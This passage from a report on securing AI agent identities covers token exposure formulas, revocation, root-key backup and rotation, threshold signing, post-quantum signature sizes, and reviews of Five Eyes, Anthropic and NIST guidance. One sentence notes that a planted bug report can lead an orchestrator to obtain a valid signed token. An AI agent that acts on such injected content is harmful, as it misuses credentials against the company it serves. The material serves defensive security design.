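Shorter-lived tokens limit the damage from a theft, but how much depends on what the attacker stole. Let `L` be the token's lifetime, `D` the time the company takes to detect the theft, and `P` the time a revocation takes to reach the verifiers.

An attacker who has only copied a token can use it until it expires. If the verifiers check for revoked tokens, it may stop working sooner:

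`exposure without checks = L`

`exposure with checks = min(L, D + P)`

This assumes that the token was new when the attacker copied it. Otherwise `L` is the time it had left. An attacker who controls the agent can keep renewing until the company notices and the issuer cuts the agent off, then use the last token:

`exposure without checks = D + L`

`exposure with checks = D + min(L, P)`

Suppose the company needs an hour to detect the attack and ten minutes to spread the revocation.

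| Attack | Do verifiers check for revocation? | Five-minute token | One-day token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | No | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Copied token | Yes | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Control of the agent | No | 65 minutes | 25 hours |
| Control of the agent | Yes | 65 minutes | 70 minutes |

A revocation that takes ten minutes to spread makes no difference to tokens that expire in five, which is why SPIRE can rely mainly on expiry, but it makes a large difference to tokens that last a day. Neither short lifetimes nor revocation helps much if an attacker controls the agent and the company is slow to notice. If detection takes a month, as it did in the Microsoft breach, the attacker can keep getting new five-minute tokens for that whole month.

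Proof of possession reduces the copied-token rows to zero if the attacker cannot also copy the private key. It doesn't change the other rows, because an attacker who controls the agent can use the key.

A verifier also needs a rule for when it cannot get an up-to-date answer about revocation. Web browsers have often accepted the certificate in this situation, so an attacker who could block the query could keep using a revoked certificate. The release server could instead refuse production releases whenever its revocation list is too old. An outage at the revocation service would then stop releases, which seems acceptable for production but perhaps not for a test machine.

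None of the formulas above covers theft of the issuing key, because the thief chooses the expiry date of each forged token. The forgeries work until the verifiers stop trusting the key:

`exposure = min(time left on the key's certificate, D + P)`

If a thief steals an intermediate key that lasts a day, the exposure lasts at most 24 hours, provided the thief cannot steal the next key too. Microsoft's 2016 key had no expiry date that verifiers enforced, so only detection could end the exposure.

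### Recovering from a lost key

A company rarely needs a backup of an agent's identity key. If the chip fails, the registry can issue a card for a new key, and anyone can still check the agent's old signatures with the old public key. But if the agent also used the chip to encrypt its stored data, it can't recover that data without the key, so the company should use a separate key for encryption and back that one up.

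Losing a root key is much more serious. Existing tokens keep working, but the company cannot certify another intermediate key, and verifiers will not trust a new root until someone installs it on each one. The company has to prepare for this before the device holding the root key fails.

**Spare keys.** The company creates two root keys in separate HSMs and gives both public keys to every verifier from the start. It keeps the second HSM switched off in another building. Neither private key leaves its device. If the first key is stolen, verifiers can stop trusting it and continue with the second. But a thief who gets either key can forge certificates.

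**Wrapped backups.** Many HSMs can export a key in encrypted form:

`backup = Enc_W(signing key)`

Only a device that holds the wrapping key `W` can restore the signing key from its backup. The company can divide `W` among several employees so that no one of them can restore the key alone. But the signing key is only as safe as `W`. The backup also doesn't help after a theft, because it restores the same stolen key. A TPM can also transfer some keys to another TPM in encrypted form, but only if their creator allowed this when making them.

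**Threshold signing.** Several devices each hold a share of the private key and cooperate to make a signature, so the whole key never has to exist in one place. RSA gives a simple example. If two devices hold `d1` and `d2`, where `d1 + d2 = d`, each makes a partial signature and anyone can multiply the two together:

`h^d1 × h^d2 = h^(d1 + d2) = h^d mod n`

With `n = 33`, `d = 7` and `h = 4`, the devices might hold the shares 3 and 4. Their partial signatures are 31 and 25, and `31 × 25 mod 33 = 16`, which equals `4^7 mod 33`, so the verifier sees an ordinary signature.

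This version fails if either device breaks. Other schemes let any two of three devices sign. One of them, FROST, produces signatures that an ordinary Ed25519 verifier accepts.

To see the trade-off, suppose each year every device independently has a 5% chance of being broken into and a 2% chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 5% | 2% |
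| The same key in two devices | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three devices | 0.73% | 0.12% |

The percentages are invented, but for any small risk, a backup protects against loss and makes theft easier, while threshold signing reduces both risks. The calculation depends on the devices being independent. One attack could compromise three devices that are the same model and share an administrator.

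Threshold signing by itself does not stop misuse. If all three devices automatically sign whatever the orchestrator requests, a planted bug report will still produce a valid token. The extra devices help only if each one checks the request or asks a different person to approve it.

### Replacing the root

To replace a root key that is still safe, a company can proceed in this order:

1. Create the new root key and have the old one sign its public half.
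2. Distribute the new public key, and wait until every verifier has it.
3. Start certifying intermediate keys with the new root.
4. Wait for everything signed under the old root to expire.
5. Remove the old public key from every verifier.

If the company does step 3 too early, some verifiers will reject genuine tokens. If it forgets step 5, it has repeated Microsoft's mistake.

The procedure fails if a thief has the old root key, because the thief can sign a false successor. The company then has to reach its verifiers in some other way, such as a software update signed with an unrelated key. It can also prepare in advance by giving verifiers a hash of the next root's public key:

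`commitment = SHA-256(next public key)`

The verifiers later accept only a key that matches. A thief who has the current root key cannot produce a matching key if the company kept the next key somewhere else.

Organisations usually create and use important root keys in a key ceremony, a scripted event with witnesses. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, holds these ceremonies for the root key of the domain name system's signatures. At least three of seven trusted volunteers must be present to activate the HSM, and ICANN broadcasts the event. These precautions make secret misuse difficult, but they also add ways for the process to fail. ICANN had to postpone a ceremony in February 2020 because a safe would not open. It had earlier delayed replacing the key for the first time by a year, to October 2018, because some networks did not seem ready to trust the new one.

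A company has less control over the roots that belong to hardware manufacturers. If someone stole the key Intel uses to certify its processors, Intel could in principle publish a new root and issue new certificates for existing processors without changing the chips. But every verifier would have to stop trusting the old root.

Keys and secrets inside the chip are much harder to replace. A processor typically checks its first firmware against a public key, or a hash of one, that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. Anyone who steals the matching private key can sign firmware that the processor will accept. Some chips can hold several such keys and permanently disable each one. Otherwise, the owner has to replace the chip. The same applies to a secret like the root seed that Shen and Qin extracted from AMD's Milan processors. No update can make a stolen seed secret again, so verifiers have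 to exclude the affected machines.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Quantum computers are a more urgent threat to some keys than to others. An expired token would be worthless to an attacker, so an issuer can change the scheme for five-minute tokens fairly late. A public key fixed in a chip that will stay in service for fifteen years needs attention much earlier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two replacement signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both need much more space than Ed25519.

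| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signature as text in a JWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 86 characters |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 4,412 characters |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 10,475 characters |

By default, some common web servers reject request headers longer than about 8,000 characters, so an SLH-DSA token would not fit. Signature size matters much less for a root key that signs one certificate a day.

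NIST also approves two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, which suit firmware and other things that a manufacturer signs rarely. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and using a key twice can allow forgeries. Ordinary backups are therefore dangerous, because restoring one also restores an outdated record of which keys are unused. A company that wants a spare should give a second device its own set of one-time keys.

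HSM owners can often add ML-DSA through a firmware update. The TPM standard now includes ML-DSA too, but most TPMs in use support only RSA and elliptic curves, and their owners usually cannot add another scheme. A company buying computers now may have to keep them past the deadline for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures.

NIST's 2024 draft timetable would deprecate the weakest RSA and elliptic-curve signatures still allowed, including those made with 2,048-bit RSA keys, after 2030. It would disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, including Ed25519, after 2035. The National Security Agency has a stricter timetable for national security systems. New purchases for these systems generally have to support post-quantum algorithms from January 2027.

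NIST presented SLH-DSA, which is hash-based, as a backup in case the lattice-based ML-DSA proves vulnerable. For a root key that will be hard to replace, a hash-based scheme seems worth considering from the start, because an attack on lattices would not affect it.

### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates the joint guidance to 1 May and lists the six agencies behind it, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their general advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. On keys and credentials, they recommend that organisations:

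- refuse any agent or key that is not in the trusted registry
- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends
- require a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call
- sign authorized commands
- have agents prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code
- check each request at a central point that decides whether to allow it

The fresh proof is a form of proof of possession, but the agencies do not specify where an agent should keep the key used to make it. They also set no maximum lifetime for credentials and give no procedure for backing up or replacing a root key.

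The central decision point could become a bottleneck. If 1,000 agents each make one privileged call every ten seconds, it must answer 100 requests a second, and an outage would stop them all. Like SAGA's Provider, it is also a single place from which an attacker could approve forbidden requests.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners seem technically wrong to recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS shows each side who is at the other end, but they protect their messages with shared secrets, so either could have made up the record afterwards. Signing each command, which the agencies recommend separately, provides much better evidence.

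### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide for companies on 27 May and called for permissions for each task and "cryptographically rooted" identities. "Zero trust" means checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

The guide sets out three levels of protection. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), they include these requirements for identity:

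| Level | Agent identity and authentication |
|---|---|
| Foundation | Cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens |
| Enterprise | Managed certificates and mutual TLS |
| Advanced | Identity keys in an HSM or TPM, with attestation |

Anthropic's announcement instead calls the levels Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. A supplier that claims to meet the "Advanced" level could therefore mean the middle level or the top one, and in Pomerium's account only the top level includes hardware keys.

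Even the lowest level excludes static API keys, which many companies still use. Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* reports that tokens should expire within minutes. According to Pomerium, the guide treats even regularly replaced API keys as a known gap. A company cannot fix this alone because it depends on each outside service to offer something better. Anthropic's own Managed Agents service has to store long-lived tokens in its vault for some services that agents use.

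Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* proposes testing any security measure by whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, argues that the guide's short-lived tokens fail this test because a thief can use a stolen token until it expires. Hardt, who co-wrote the standard that defines bearer tokens, wants agents to sign their requests with a key that cannot leave the agent, and promotes AAuth, a protocol that works this way.

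The objection is right about copied tokens, as the exposure table shows. But Hardt's claim that a compromised machine would then yield no reusable credential is too strong, because an attacker may be able to collect signatures to use later even when the key is in hardware.

The test may be too strict. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that attackers who use AI have to pay for it, so making an attack tedious can still have some value. A token that expires after five minutes fails the test, but most companies would much rather lose that than one that lasts a year.

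Hardt also objects that the guide grants an agent access to a tool, then screens the details of each call for anything suspicious. Hardt would put those details in the permission itself, for example by allowing one payment of at most $3,000 to a named payee before Friday. AP2's mandates already work roughly like this. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* similarly argues for a separate decision on each agent, action, task and set of data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take.

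Other critics doubt that companies can follow the guide. Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, calls it a good start but unrealistic as a practical framework. Resilient Cyber says that most organisations are still in the early stages of zero trust for their human users, years after the US government published a model for it. This is a strong practical objection, because a company that has no list of its agents cannot issue each one a certificate, let alone check which are running approved code.

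*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* describes the guide's security advice as competent but criticises the guide for naming no authors or sources. It also points out factual errors, including a claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. These errors do not affect the advice on keys, but without references readers cannot easily check where that advice came from.

### NIST has asked questions but set no rules

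On 5 February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked for comments by 2 April on which standards and technologies people already use to identify agents, how to authorize and audit what agents do, and how to limit prompt injection. It also asked what problems agents create that other software does not.

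The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper uses "AI". According to the page, the project aims to produce practical guidelines based on existing standards, so companies that follow them would probably adapt tools like OAuth and SPIFFE rather than replace them.
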